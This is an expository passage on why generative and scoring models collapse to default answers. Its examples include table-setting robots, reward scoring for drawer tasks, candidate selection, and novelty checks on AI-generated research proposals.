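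Neither explanation covers every case. Baidu's ERNIE named "OpenCore AI", which is not a well-known assistant. And a developer that builds on DeepSeek's downloadable models may inherit the name too, in which case the answer is partly right.

### When any answer will do

Most commands to a robot are notional in Quine's sense, meaning that any result that fits will satisfy the user. Someone who wants two apples and an orange in a basket doesn't care which piece of fruit is on the left, and wouldn't mind if every basket looked the same. People gave Kapelyukh and colleagues' robot an average of 9.81 out of 10 for this task.

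The usual answer can be the best one. People expect the knife and fork in certain places, and a robot that varied them for no reason would be a nuisance. Kapelyukh and colleagues asked ten people to lay a table, removed one object from each arrangement, and had the robot's program put it back. The program used a generator that had learned how people usually lay tables, with no separate rules for table settings. Its typical error was about 2 cm for a knife or spoon and 5 cm for a fork.

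Like always drawing Mario, using a fixed default fails the same people every time. Some of the ten were left-handed, and Kapelyukh and colleagues reported medians, which reveal little about a minority with different habits. They suggest the program might infer left-handedness from objects the user has already placed.

Collapse also does more harm when many people need different answers. A laboratory can receive the same good proposal as a hundred others without harm, but if they all start work on it, they duplicate each other's work.

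### Exclusions, candidates and separate checks

The most direct remedy is to name the unwanted character in a negative prompt. This can work, as the experiments with Mario showed, but users can't exclude a character they have never heard of.

Luo and colleagues found a way to exclude things without listing them. Before Robometer scored an attempt, they redrew the scene with every object that the command didn't mention back in its original position. A robot that had opened the upper drawer then got no credit, because the redrawn drawer hadn't moved. With this change, success rose by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.9, about the same as with the simulator's own record. The method needs a program that can redraw the scene, which a simulator can do easily. On a real robot, 10.8% of trials with controllers trained this way ended in wrong-drawer failures, compared with 24.2% after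 training on the ordinary scores.

Rocamonde and colleagues also had some success with adding a second description that leaves out the goal, such as "a humanoid robot". The program gives less weight to whatever doesn't help distinguish "a humanoid robot kneeling" from this baseline. For kneeling, the scores then agreed better with human judgments, especially with smaller versions of CLIP.

Another option is to generate several candidates and choose among them. Whether this helps depends on how often the generator draws the same individual and on how the program chooses. If a generator draws Mario 55% of the time, at least one of eight independent pictures will almost certainly show someone else, because the chance that all eight show Mario is under 1%. If it draws him 95% of the time, that chance is 66%, so there is often no alternative to choose. The selection step can also make the problem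 worse. If the program picks the picture that best fits "videogame, plumber", and its scorer ranks Mario first, the program will pick him whenever he appears at least once. With the first generator, it would then return him 99.8% of the time instead of 55%.

Hatch and colleagues avoided this by training a separate model to choose among candidate pictures. It estimates whether going from the current scene to a candidate would make progress on the command. The wrong answers in its training were pictures paired with another command, pictures from another recording, and recordings played backwards. This model and a change that made the controller less sensitive to flaws in generated pictures together improved success by about 25% relative to the original systems.

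A request for something new needs separate checks for fit and novelty, because an excellent old idea can beat a decent new one on a single quality score. Novelty is harder to check. Si and colleagues' program searched for papers similar to each proposal, asked a language model to compare the proposal with the ten closest, and discarded it if one was substantially the same. This check removed only about 1% of proposals, and experts later found copied proposals among those that had passed.

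Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o disguise 480 published papers as new proposals, then asked two language models to detect the copying. Both models recognised about 89% of the copies when they were given the original paper. When they had to find it through a search engine, one recognised 51% and the other 69%, because they often didn't find the right paper to compare. The plagiarism checker Turnitin and OpenScholar, an academic search system, found none of the 36 copies they were given. A novelty check therefore has to look for the same idea under different names, which in this study still took an expert in the field.
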